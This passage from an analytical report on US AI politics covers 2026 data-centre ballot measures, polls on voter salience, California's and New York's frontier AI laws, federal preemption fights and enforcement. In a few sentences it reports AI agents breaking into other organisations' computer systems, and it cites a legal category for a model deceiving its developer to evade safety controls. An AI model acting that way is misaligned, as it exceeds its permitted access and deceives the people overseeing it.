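where s is the share of voters who choose on the AI rule, f is the share of them who side with Adams, and p is Adams's share among everyone else. Here f is 0.7 and p is 0.46, so Adams needs s to be above about 17%. In a closer race, with p at 0.49, 5% would be enough. An issue that few people vote on can decide a close election, but a candidate in a safe seat can usually ignore it.

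Many real voters don't have a choice like the one between Adams and Baker. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) rated every member of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster) in five areas. The parties' averages were close on safety, jobs, regulation and national security, but differed clearly on data centres, where Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

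Voters who did see a difference often ignored it for other reasons. In the CBS exit poll, 62% of Republicans opposed a new data centre in their community, but they still voted mostly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026).

### What the local measures did

The side that favoured limits on data centres won 40 of the 41 local votes on 3 November 2026. The table uses the classification in Bonatesta (2026), *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures*, from the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia.

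| What the measure would do | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centres | 5 | Passed |
| Ban some data centres, usually large ones | 12 | Passed |
| Pause development for six months | 3 | Passed |
| Introduce zoning where there was none | 2 | Passed |
| Require a public vote on certain large developments | 2 | Passed |
| Make developers who seek tax breaks give financial guarantees | 1 | Passed |
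| Express opposition, without legal force | 2 | Passed |
| Express support, without legal force | 7 | Failed |
| Rezone land so that a developer could build | 4 | Failed |
| Allow data centres in a particular area | 1 | Failed |
| Uphold a village's terms for a deal with a developer | 1 | Failed |
| Require a review of large industrial projects | 1 | Failed |

The only defeat for limits was the review requirement in Harwood, North Dakota. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) counts 47 measures, of which the side favoring restrictions won 46. This count differs from Ballotpedia's at least partly because Lundry's tracker includes seven votes on pauses in Maine, while Ballotpedia includes three.

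A yes vote meant more limits in 28 of Ballotpedia's 41 measures, and 27 of those passed. People who know little about a measure often vote no to be safe, so their caution can't explain these results.

The measures did less than some of the coverage suggested. Nine of the 41 votes had no legal force, and the three pauses expire after six months. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) therefore overstates their effect when it says that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned data centres or halted all planned ones. Some of the other votes came too late to change much. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the rezoning of some 546 acres, but the developer's deal had reportedly fallen through during the summer. The bans will mostly affect projects that nobody has proposed yet.

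Ohio had 21 of the measures. In the Ohio city of Piqua, where Meta plans a $1 billion data centre, Stanciuc reports that residents voted to recall the mayor and two city commissioners who had backed the project. A recall removes officials before their terms end, so, like a ballot measure, it lets voters act on one grievance without waiting for an election that is also about taxes and schools.

Georgia unbundles the issue in another way, by electing the five commissioners who regulate its electricity companies. Besley and Coate's earlier paper, *Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (2003), argues that such elections favour consumers, because when a governor appoints the regulators, voters must weigh regulation together with all the governor's other policies. Georgia's commission had been Republican for about thirty years when data centres' effect on electricity bills became a major issue in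 its elections. Democrats won two seats in 2025 and a third in November 2026, which gave them control (Ruddock, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, 2026).

### Were these towns typical?

The towns that voted were not a random sample, because towns that welcome data centres have little reason to hold a vote. More than half of the measures began as citizen initiatives, according to Mahoney, so residents had to be angry enough to collect signatures. The group Conserve Ohio supported campaigns in ten cities and villages, and all ten succeeded. Andrew Mamo, who advised several Democratic campaigns, warned against treating local opposition as a national mandate, since parts of the country want the investment (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

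So the result of 40 out of 41 is weak evidence of how often data centres would lose if every town voted. The size of the majorities is better evidence. In Lundry's count, 73% of about 260,000 votes went to the side favouring restrictions. A similar share, 76%, opposed a new data centre in their community in the NBC and CBS exit polls, which both covered voters well beyond these towns. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a university poll in Ohio in which 71% favoured a temporary statewide ban on construction. Most towns would probably vote for limits if asked, though perhaps by smaller margins and with more exceptions.

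Voters' answers about data centres depend on the location they are asked about. In a Stockton University survey, New Jersey voters split 40% to 40% on data centres nationally, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% in their own town. Votes against a local data centre are therefore poor evidence that people want fewer nationwide, since many would accept one in another town.

Lundry found a similar pattern in the ballot measures. The side favouring restrictions averaged 81% on advisory questions that asked whether voters wanted data centres, 71% on bans above a certain size, and 51% on procedural rules that didn't mention data centres. Different towns voted on different questions, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. The procedural rules had the weakest support, even though they would often be the most useful for controlling future projects. Most proposals for governing frontier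 models are also procedural, such as requirements for outside audits, which are harder to picture than a building next to a school.

### What voters objected to

Electricity bills were the most common worry about data centres in a national survey of 1,952 registered voters by the polling firm TrueDot.ai. In the survey, 23% named higher bills, 15% harm from AI, 15% strain on the grid and 13% water use. OpenAI paid for the survey, and a finding that people mostly object to prices rather than AI suits the company. But the finding has other support. In a University of Houston poll that Lundry cites, 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. Trapnell also mentions the land that data centres take up and the noise of their cooling systems and generators.

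Opposition to data centres is probably about more than electricity bills, so developers are unlikely to overcome it just by paying more for their power. Only a minority in the Politico poll cited earlier would support a local data centre even before the question mentioned a higher bill. The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan heard focus groups describe the buildings as "soulless" places where nobody works, and some participants wondered whether they would be used for surveillance. Mills reports that telling participants how data centres support GPS and Netflix did little to persuade some of them, who saw no reason to build more when those services already worked.

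Some of the anger was about not having a say. In the TrueDot survey, 28% said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, compared with 23% who cited the data centres themselves. Wilmington's residents were overruling their city council, and voters in Ashville, Ohio, threw out their village's deal with a developer.

### Did AI decide 56% of votes or 1%?

The NBC exit poll and a poll by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, appear to contradict each other on how much AI mattered in the congressional elections. In the NBC poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. In the Cygnal poll, Buchanan said, AI was "literally the bottom option", and 1% named it as what drove their vote. Most other results fall between these two.

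| Poll | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrueDot, first half of sample | Data centres influenced vote "a lot" or "some" | 57% |
| NBC exit poll | AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor | 56% |
| TrueDot, second half of sample | Data centres influenced vote, after a yes-or-no question | 33% |
| AP Voter Poll | AI data centres were "crucial" | About 25% |
| NBC, before the election | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
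| TrueDot | Data centres were the most important issue in the vote | 3% |
| Cygnal | AI was what drove the vote | 1% |

The high figures come from *prompted* questions, which name an issue and ask how much it mattered. Respondents can give the same answer about every issue, and many nearly do. In the NBC exit poll, 90% called government corruption a crucial or major factor, 89% the cost of living, 74% the war in Iran and 73% immigration enforcement. With the 56% for AI, these figures add up to 382%, so the average voter rated almost four of the five issues as crucial or major.

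Polls that ask voters to name the single most important issue push most issues close to zero. An issue could be everyone's third priority and still get 0%. In PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026), about four in ten voters named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy. The remaining 30% or so were split among health care, immigration, crime, AI and everything else.

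TrueDot tested the effect of wording by randomly splitting its sample in half. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% reported some influence. It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported an influence. Because the split was random, the 24-point gap must come almost entirely from the wording. Many people will say an issue influenced their vote if they are asked only how much it did.

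None of these polls measures s, the share of voters whose choice depended on AI. In the Adams and Baker example, an s of 1% would add only a quarter of a point to Adams's vote, while 33% would add about eight points, enough to win the election. The ranked polls probably understate s. A voter whose main issue is the cost of living may find the candidates equally good on it and choose between them based on data centres instead. The libertarian magazine Reason points out that voters worry about data centres mainly because of electricity prices, so polls will record some of the anger about them as concern about the cost of living. The prompted polls almost certainly overstate s, because people who were going to vote for a Democrat anyway could truthfully say they disliked the Republican's position on data centres.

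The election results are inconclusive. Newsweek found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next morning were AI boosters. This is weak evidence without the share of boosters among the Republicans who won, since the party as a whole leans that way and was losing seats everywhere. Reason mentions an analysis in which Democrats who featured data centres in their advertisements tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. That isn't decisive either, because candidates may have used the issue more in harder races, and it would not have distinguished them from their opponents if those opponents had also turned against data centres.

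Stanciuc reports that on 21 September Governor Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits. Abbott still lost to Gina Hinojosa, who had promised a moratorium. The halt is better evidence for premise 3 than the defeat, because a governor who had presided over the industry's rapid growth changed course while in office. Mamo saw the halt as a sign of public pressure, but had not seen Abbott's private polls.

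Voters may also want action on an issue that has low salience. When Cygnal asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, respondents put AI companies and data centres alongside health insurers and drug companies. Most of them evidently wanted something done about AI, though they hadn't voted on it. In Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026), a spring survey of senior congressional staff, only 6% expected AI and data centres to be among voters' three most important issues, while 93% chose inflation and the cost of living. Staff who believe that voters want AI regulation but won't vote on it have little reason to side with voters over donors, which is the situation Culpepper describes.

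### Incidents that might have focused attention

An issue that few voters follow can gain wide attention overnight because of what political scientists call a *focusing event*. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland describes such events as sudden, rare and harmful to an identifiable place or group. The public and policymakers learn of them at about the same time, he says. Oil spills and plane crashes are good examples.

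The effect can be large but brief. Shortly after a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in Uvalde, Texas, in May 2022, 55% of voters rated gun policy as extremely important to their vote, level with the economy. By October, the figure had fallen by 17 points (Gallup, 2022). Congress had passed a gun law within about a month of the shooting. Supporters of a law need to have a bill ready when such an event happens, because by the next election the issue will matter less to many voters.

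In 2026, AI companies disclosed several incidents in which their own agents had got into other organisations' computer systems. These incidents look like warnings of worse to come, but there is little sign that they changed what voters cared about. The share of Americans who thought AI was moving too fast was almost the same in AP-NORC's September poll as in Pew's February survey. In the TrueDot survey at the end of October, fewer people worried about harm from AI than about electricity bills, even when the subject was data centres.

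The incidents lacked most of the features of a focusing event that Birkland lists. They had few obvious victims, and the public often learned of them from a company's report weeks or months later. They may have mattered more to legislators and regulators, who read such reports. A data centre takes years to build, so it isn't a focusing event either, but it has a known address and neighbours who get monthly utility bills.

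### California's initiative on children and AI

Harm to children comes closer to Birkland's description. By late 2025, parents had sued Character.AI and OpenAI over the suicides of teenagers who had used their chatbots. California's legislature passed a bill to keep children away from companion chatbots unless their makers could rule out certain dangers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October. Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, then proposed a statewide ballot initiative. OpenAI filed a rival one, and in January 2026 the two merged their proposals into one measure on age checks, parental controls and independent safety audits.

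An initiative can change the law without a public vote if legislators fear that it will pass. In 2018, a property developer collected enough signatures to put a privacy law before California's voters. The legislature passed its own privacy law in late June, on the last day the developer could withdraw the measure. Researchers disagree on how common this is. Elisabeth Gerber found in 1996 that laws on parental consent for abortion were closer to what voters wanted in states with initiatives. In the same year, Edward Lascher, Michael Hagen and Steven Rochlin looked at a wider range of policies and found no such advantage.

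Californians did not get to vote on the children's measure in November 2026, and it probably did not influence the legislature either. Legislators had already passed a strict bill in 2025, before either initiative existed, but the governor stopped it. The merged measure could even have restricted legislators, because California's legislature generally can't amend a law that voters have passed unless the law itself allows it. A company that helps write an initiative may therefore be able to protect itself from stricter rules later. Ballot measures take an issue out of party politics, but whoever can pay to gather half a million or more signatures still has considerable control over what voters are asked.

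## How public demand becomes law, or is blocked

Most AI rules go through a legislature rather than a public vote. The legislature must pass a bill, a governor or president must sign it and, if it is a state law, Congress must not override it. Premise 4 is that popular rules survive these steps and change what companies deploy. Between 2024 and 2026, rules for frontier models went through this process twice in California and once in New York, and lost many of their strictest parts each time.

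### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote SB 1047, the California bill that rival pollsters described so differently in 2024. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, to hire outside auditors, and to hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025).

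Wiener had already made several concessions before the legislature passed the bill. An earlier version let California's attorney general sue a developer for careless safety practices before any harm occurred. Anthropic asked for a change, and the final version allowed suits only once serious harm had happened or was imminent, as Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reports. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote on behalf of one of the bill's co-sponsors, lists other concessions. Wiener dropped a planned state office for frontier models and required developers to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Some amendments made the bill stricter, such as one requiring developers to publish their safety plans.

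Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 anyway. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected that the bill covered only the largest models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller ones proved as dangerous. A year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, whose main duties also apply only to the largest models, and only when the developer has more than $500 million in annual revenue. The focus on large models was therefore probably not his decisive objection. The bigger difference between the bills is how little SB 53 requires of companies. The San Francisco Public Press counted 165 companies and organisations that had registered opposition to SB 1047.

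After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. One of its three leaders was the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, an opponent of SB 1047 whose AI startup had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Even so, the group's June 2025 report emphasised independent evaluation of companies' safety practices. SB 53 would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in September 2025, a week before the final votes.

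The Assembly committee lists the removal of the audits among several changes that legislators made "to address opposition concerns". They also cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, took whistleblower protection away from contractors, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers. The July draft required companies to report the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned. Someone who has the weights can train away the model's safeguards. The final law requires a report only if the theft leads to death or injury.

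Nobody has said publicly who asked for each change. The bill came out weaker from the Assembly's appropriations committee, which decides in private which bills may proceed. Wiener's communications director told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions. Wiener said he couldn't recall many of the details.

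Gizmodo, citing Politico, reports that the industry was partly responsible for the lighter duties for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. But the California Chamber of Commerce and two other trade groups opposed exempting small developers, arguing that they can build dangerous models too. Quiet politics can evidently persist within an issue that makes the news, since a voter could easily learn that California had passed an AI safety law, but not who had taken the audits out of it.

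### New York's RAISE Act

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, which Alex Bores had co-written. The bill prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damage.

New York governors can agree to sign a bill if legislators promise to amend it the following year. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, did this with the RAISE Act instead of vetoing it. Her draft amendments replaced the bill's entire text with a near copy of SB 53 (Axios, *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul proposes major changes to AI bill*, 2025). She reportedly threatened a veto if legislators refused (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). Her stated reason was that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity"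 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026).

Legislators won some things back. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that companies will have 72 hours to report a serious incident, instead of the 15 days Hochul had proposed to match California, and that a new state office will oversee the law. The sponsors lost the ban on releasing unsafe models and a rule that would have covered developers based on their spending on computing, including well-funded startups and Chinese companies with little revenue. Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026.

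The table compares the versions. The New York columns rely mainly on Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it | RAISE Act, as amended (in force from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk | Yes | No | Yes | No |
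| Outside audits | Yes | No | Accounts differ | No |
| Time to report a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the computing cost of training | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| Maximum fine, later violations | 30% of that cost | $1 million | $30 million | $3 million |

New York's final law doesn't require audits. Cooley says that the 2026 amendments removed the requirement, while MultiState says that legislators had removed it earlier. For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, the maximum fine for a first violation would have been $100 million under SB 1047, compared with $1 million under either law.

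The threat of a veto changed New York's law almost as much as the actual veto changed California's, so counting only vetoes would overstate the success of the New York bill's supporters. Bores still saw progress in the result, saying it proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety".

### How close the laws come to what people asked for

Large majorities in AIPI's June 2026 poll wanted mandatory safety and security standards and a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. SB 53 requires neither, and in the committee's words it "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what companies disclose. Instead, each large developer must write, publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks. The amended RAISE Act takes the same approach.

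Americans in Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment preferred that governments rather than companies write the rules, but these two laws let companies write most of them. The laws also do little about AI programs that make decisions in banking or health care, which most of the Program for Public Consultation's respondents wanted the government to test before release.

Both laws still move policy in the direction the public favours. Before SB 53, no state required developers of frontier models to publish standardised information about safety. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, which co-sponsored the bill, calls it "evidence-generating policy" because the reports should help legislators write better rules later. Caughey and Warshaw found that states' small responses to public opinion accumulate over the years. AI rules could build up the same way, but only if Congress lets states keep passing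 them.

### Attempts to override state laws

In 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on state and local AI regulation. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, led the effort to pass the ban in the Senate. State attorneys general and more than 260 state legislators objected, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban.

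Senators agreed less than the margin suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal once the ban was certain to lose. But the result was what most voters wanted, even though the industry badly wanted the ban. This was partly because state officials were defending their own powers, and they are much better organised than the public.

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state laws | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
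| July 2025 | Ban in the budget bill | No state or local AI regulation for ten years | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Ban in the annual defence bill | No enforcement of state AI laws | Congress left it out |
| 11 December 2025 | Trump's executive order | Lawsuits and conditions on federal money | Voided no state law by itself |
| June 2026 | Obernolte-Trahan draft | Three-year override of laws on developing models | Discussion draft |
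| September 2026 | Senate draft | Override, with no published text | Not passed |
| November 2026 | Revisions of the FRONTIER Act and outline of the SAFE AI Act | Stronger state laws would stand | Not passed |

In the executive order, Trump also told his advisers to recommend a national law that would not override state laws on child safety or, for the most part, data centres. These are the AI issues that voters have been angriest about. The administration was trying to clear away state rules, but it seems to have thought these ones too popular to attack.

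In June 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the bill would override state laws on how companies develop models, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. A state could therefore still regulate how a chatbot talks with children, but not how the underlying model is trained.

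The draft would have replaced the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules that included audits, according to Trahan's office, and fines of up to $1 million a day. That is more than either California or New York had enacted. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman whose group campaigns for AI safeguards, objected that the draft would make the current minimum for state laws the maximum. His group paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to drop the override of state laws. By November, Trahan wanted stronger state laws to remain in force.

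Three senators, including Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, were meanwhile negotiating a stricter bill, according to a Reuters report cited in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would make developers design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in court. That would restore at the national level a version of what both governors had refused to accept, although the negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have. The bill would also override state AI laws.

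### The case for one national rule

Supporters of an override want "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes", as Trump put it. They fear that complying with dozens of different laws would slow American companies and let China catch up. Trahan's office argued that the federal government should handle audits and transparency standards because it can implement them better. Anthropic, which supported SB 53, also said that Congress would ideally regulate frontier models.

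There is also a democratic argument for a national rule. A company is unlikely to train one model for California and another for Ohio, so a strict California law would affect people in 49 other states who had no vote on it. Americans who want the federal government to take the lead on AI may have a similar concern.

For frontier models, however, the predicted patchwork of conflicting state laws has mostly not appeared so far. California and New York now use the same definition of a frontier model and the same revenue threshold, and they require nearly the same safety plan. The law firm Cooley advises clients that they can handle both laws with one approach if they watch for differences such as the reporting deadlines. Both states also let companies report incidents under federal rules instead, once suitable rules exist. The patchwork argument is stronger for the hundreds of other state AI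 laws, which cover everything from hiring to rent-setting software.

Congress could set a minimum national standard and let states go further, as federal law does for the minimum wage. Companies would know the least they had to do in every state, though they would not get the uniform rules they want. The polls suggest that voters would prefer this to a ban on state laws, especially while there is no federal standard to replace those laws.

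### What the new Congress can do

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a general AI law, a safety law for frontier models or a law overriding state AI laws. Its clearest achievement on AI was the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including AI-generated ones, without their consent and requires websites to remove them.

In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found legislators more willing to regulate in September but expected slow progress. *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) reported that, at the end of that month, only a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs had a plausible chance of passing before the election. That measure fits the evidence on salience, since electricity bills were what voters most often disliked about data centres.

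Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They can hold hearings, subpoena company executives and refuse to pass an override without the president's help. Passing new laws is harder because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats must find four Republicans. If the president vetoes a bill, they need two-thirds of each chamber, including 11 Republican senators and about 31 House Republicans.

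The veto can weaken a law without the president's ever using it, as Hochul's threat did in New York. Suppose a scale of strictness runs from 0, no federal rules, to 10. The majority in Congress wants 8 and the president wants 3. If the alternative is no law, the president should sign any bill that is closer to 3 than 0 is, so Congress can get as far as 6. A president who wants 1 will accept nothing above 2. In general, when Congress can't override a veto, the strictest bill that can pass is

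x = 2p

where p is the strictness the president prefers.

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) makes a similar argument and welcomes the result. Londono says the veto threat is a chance to pass a moderate law, since the administration wants light regulation. The simple model leaves out two ways for Democrats to do better. They could offer the president an override of state laws in exchange for stricter federal rules, which is roughly the bargain in the June and September drafts. Or they could attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that the president can't easily veto, as Republicans tried with their ban on state laws in 2025.

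Democrats must also agree among themselves. Lau and colleagues note that some incoming committee leaders lobbied against a special House committee on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. The states may move faster, since Democrats won six more governorships and full control of six more state governments. But Hochul and Newsom are both Democrats, so one-party control doesn't guarantee a strict law.

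### Why chatbot rules came sooner

New York enacted rules for companion chatbots in a budget bill that Governor Hochul signed in May 2025, before the legislature passed the RAISE Act. According to MultiState, the rules require makers of AI companions to have a procedure for responding to users who talk about harming themselves, and to notify users that they are talking to an AI. California passed a similar law, SB 243, that October. By then parents were suing over the deaths of teenagers, and legislators could easily explain the problem to voters.

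SB 243 probably became law so quickly because it costs companies little, as well as because of public sympathy. It mostly requires warnings, reminders and a plan for emergencies. In the month he signed it, Newsom vetoed Common Sense Media's stricter bill on the same subject, which might have made companies lose their younger customers. Public concern about children seems to have been enough to pass a law, but not the strictest version.

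New York's other AI laws of 2025 follow a similar pattern. Advertisers must disclose when they use synthetic performers, and landlords may not use algorithms to avoid competing on rent. Each law covers one easily described practice, and legislators could pass it without deciding how safe a frontier model should be. Across the country, states enacted over 100 AI laws in 2025 out of well over 1,000 bills, or roughly one in ten. Narrow bills probably passed at a higher rate than broad ones.

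Child safety also gets priority in Congress. Cruz cancelled a committee session before the August 2026 recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety legislation. Work on child safety may help broader AI regulation if it gets legislators used to regulating AI. But a politician who has voted for a popular law on children and chatbots can tell voters that something has been done, and feel less pressure to support a harder bill.

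### The European Union and Britain

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, is the kind of law that Americans seem to want, judging by polls. It bans a few uses of AI and sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Their developers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system meets the requirements before they sell it, although in most cases they can do this check themselves. Lundgren and Tallberg judged the EU's approach the closest to public preferences in the seven countries they surveyed.

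Most of these duties do not yet apply. Companies were due to comply from August 2026, but the EU postponed the deadline to December 2027 for most high-risk systems, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The technical standards companies needed were late, and European leaders had become worried about competing with the United States and China. The EU took more than three years to pass the original law after first proposing it, but less than a year to postpone part of it.

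Part of the Act already applies despite the delay. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the strictest of them apply by default to models trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. But premise 4 must also hold after a law passes, and companies may find it easier to delay a technical duty than to defeat a popular bill, because fewer people are watching.

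Britain has far fewer veto points than the United States. A government with a majority in the House of Commons can pass almost any law. In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models, and it then won a very large majority. The rules did not stall for lack of public support. In a survey by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72% of the British public said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI.

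Britain still has no general AI law. *The Guardian* reported in February 2025 that ministers were delaying their bill partly to align with the Trump administration. Governments that want investment from AI companies have a reason to hesitate even when nobody is lobbying them, which is the structural power Culpepper describes. American veto points can't fully explain weak AI laws, since a British government can prevent one by not introducing a bill. Voters can next object at an election, where many other issues will also influence their choice.

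### Whose demand is it?

In September and November 2026, heads of AI companies called for rules or a slower pace of development. If Congress passes a safety law in 2027, it may be responding to the public, the companies or both. The law would be another possible case of coincidental representation. A majority has little control if it gets its way only when large companies agree.

SB 53 shows how hard it is to separate the influence of voters from that of companies. The public favoured regulation, but Anthropic also backed the bill, writing that it would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other frontier companies already followed. Legislators could have voted for it solely to satisfy voters or solely to satisfy Anthropic.

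Better evidence of public influence comes from provisions on which the public and companies disagree. The clearest example is the proposed ban on state AI laws, which much of the industry wanted and most voters didn't. The ban failed, but the public had the easier task of stopping a bill. When the public wanted strict provisions kept in a bill, such as bans on releasing dangerous models, opponents usually got them removed. If Congress passes a law in 2027 over the objections of most AI companies, and it requires outside testing, imposes large fines and allows stricter state laws, that will be much stronger evidence than a law that only requires companies to publish safety plans.

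Timing also helps show whether legislators respond to the public or to companies. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, two years before the company leaders' calls and despite opposition from most of the industry, so some legislators were clearly willing to act without the companies' support. Researchers could also compare legislators whose districts differ in their support for AI rules but have similar numbers of AI jobs and donors. If public opinion matters, legislators with more supportive voters should vote for stricter rules. The most revealing case would be a bill that failed after companies withdrew their support, while the polls stayed the same. Such a bill probably depended on the companies' support.

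Company leaders may also be responding to the public. An executive who expects voters to demand harsh rules after an accident has good reason to ask for moderate ones now. In that case the public has influence, but the company chooses which rules to propose. Internal emails and early drafts would be better evidence of this than speeches, since they could show whether a company changed its position after a bad poll or after seeing that a bill was likely to pass anyway.

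### Inspectors and fines

A law changes deployment only if someone can detect violations and punish them. Under SB 53, California's attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish a safety plan or to follow the one it published. But the developer may redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, and the law gives the state no authority to read the redacted text, according to the San Francisco Public Press. SB 1047 would have given the attorney general access to the full text. Without that access or audits, the state will depend heavily on whistleblowers and on what companies choose to reveal.

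SB 53's duty to report incidents has large gaps. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer generally has to report only harm on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, or a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. So a developer might not have to report an AI agent that breaks into another company's computers, as some did in 2026, if nobody is hurt.

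The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is about a millionth of what OpenAI or Anthropic was worth in September 2026, equivalent to 20 cents for a household with $200,000. Suppose a company could earn an extra $50 million by skipping a month of safety tests that its own plan requires. Even if it were certain to get caught, a single $1 million fine would leave it $49 million better off. The June federal draft's maximum of $1 million a day would total about $30 million for the month, still leaving the company about $20 million better off.

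Companies have other reasons to comply. Breaking a published promise is embarrassing and could help someone who sues the company over an accident. Alexandra Tsalidis of the Future of Life Institute told the San Francisco Public Press that even a low fine gives companies some reason to obey. California's chatbot law also lets people who suffer harm sue the company themselves, without waiting for the attorney general. The frontier laws in California and New York don't give individuals that right.

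New York will have the stronger regulator. Its new office sits within the Department of Financial Services, which has experience supervising companies' cybersecurity. From January 2027, large developers may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee towards the office's costs. The office can also require additional reports by regulation, without another bill. It could use that power to recover some of what the legislature lost to Hochul, though rulemaking is a technical process that companies follow closely and voters rarely hear about.

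## Consumer sovereignty and market concentration

Customers may be able to demand more of AI companies where the law requires little. Cancelling a subscription takes a minute and doesn't require a new law. But customers can control what companies sell only if they can see what they are buying (premise 6), they can switch to something better (premise 7), and the companies need their money (premise 8).

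### Pennies as votes

Economists were comparing shopping with voting well before William Harold Hutt's 1936 book on consumer sovereignty. Desmarais-Tremblay's *W. H. Hutt and the Conceptualization of Consumers’ Sovereignty* quotes the American economist Frank Fetter, who wrote in 1905 that in a market "every penny gives a right of vote". Ludwig von Mises went further in 1922, calling the market a democracy in which consumers can dismiss their deputies immediately. Hutt defined consumers as sovereign when, as citizens, they have not handed over to political institutions the power they exercise by buying or refusing to buy. A reviewer in *The Economic Journal* admitted to not understanding this definition.

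Penny votes are unequal because some people have far more money to spend. Hutt accepted this inequality partly because he offered consumer sovereignty as an ideal for judging economies, and that ideal assumed equality of opportunity. He also thought competition needed a strong state to enforce it, and he doubted that persuasive advertising did society much good. So even Hutt, who popularised the idea, expected consumers to be sovereign only under certain conditions.

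Consumer choice keeps AI products in line with public preferences only under fairly demanding conditions. Buyers have to know what they are getting, have real alternatives, and be able to switch easily. The product's harms also have to fall on the buyer, because a customer has little reason to refuse a product that harms only other people.

### A safeguard worth $330 that nobody sells

When customers have no alternatives, a company may leave out a feature that most of them would gladly pay for. In *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975), the economist Michael Spence explained that a monopolist sets quality to suit its *marginal buyers*, the customers who would leave after a small rise in price or fall in quality, because they determine how much more it can charge. Its loyal customers may care much more about quality, but they will stay either way, so prices don't reflect how much they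 care.

Suppose a monopolist sells a chatbot to 100 users. Eighty of them would pay up to $22 a month for it and another $4 for a privacy safeguard. The other twenty would pay up to $20 for the chatbot and another $0.50 for the safeguard. The safeguard costs the monopolist $2 per user, and there are no other running costs.

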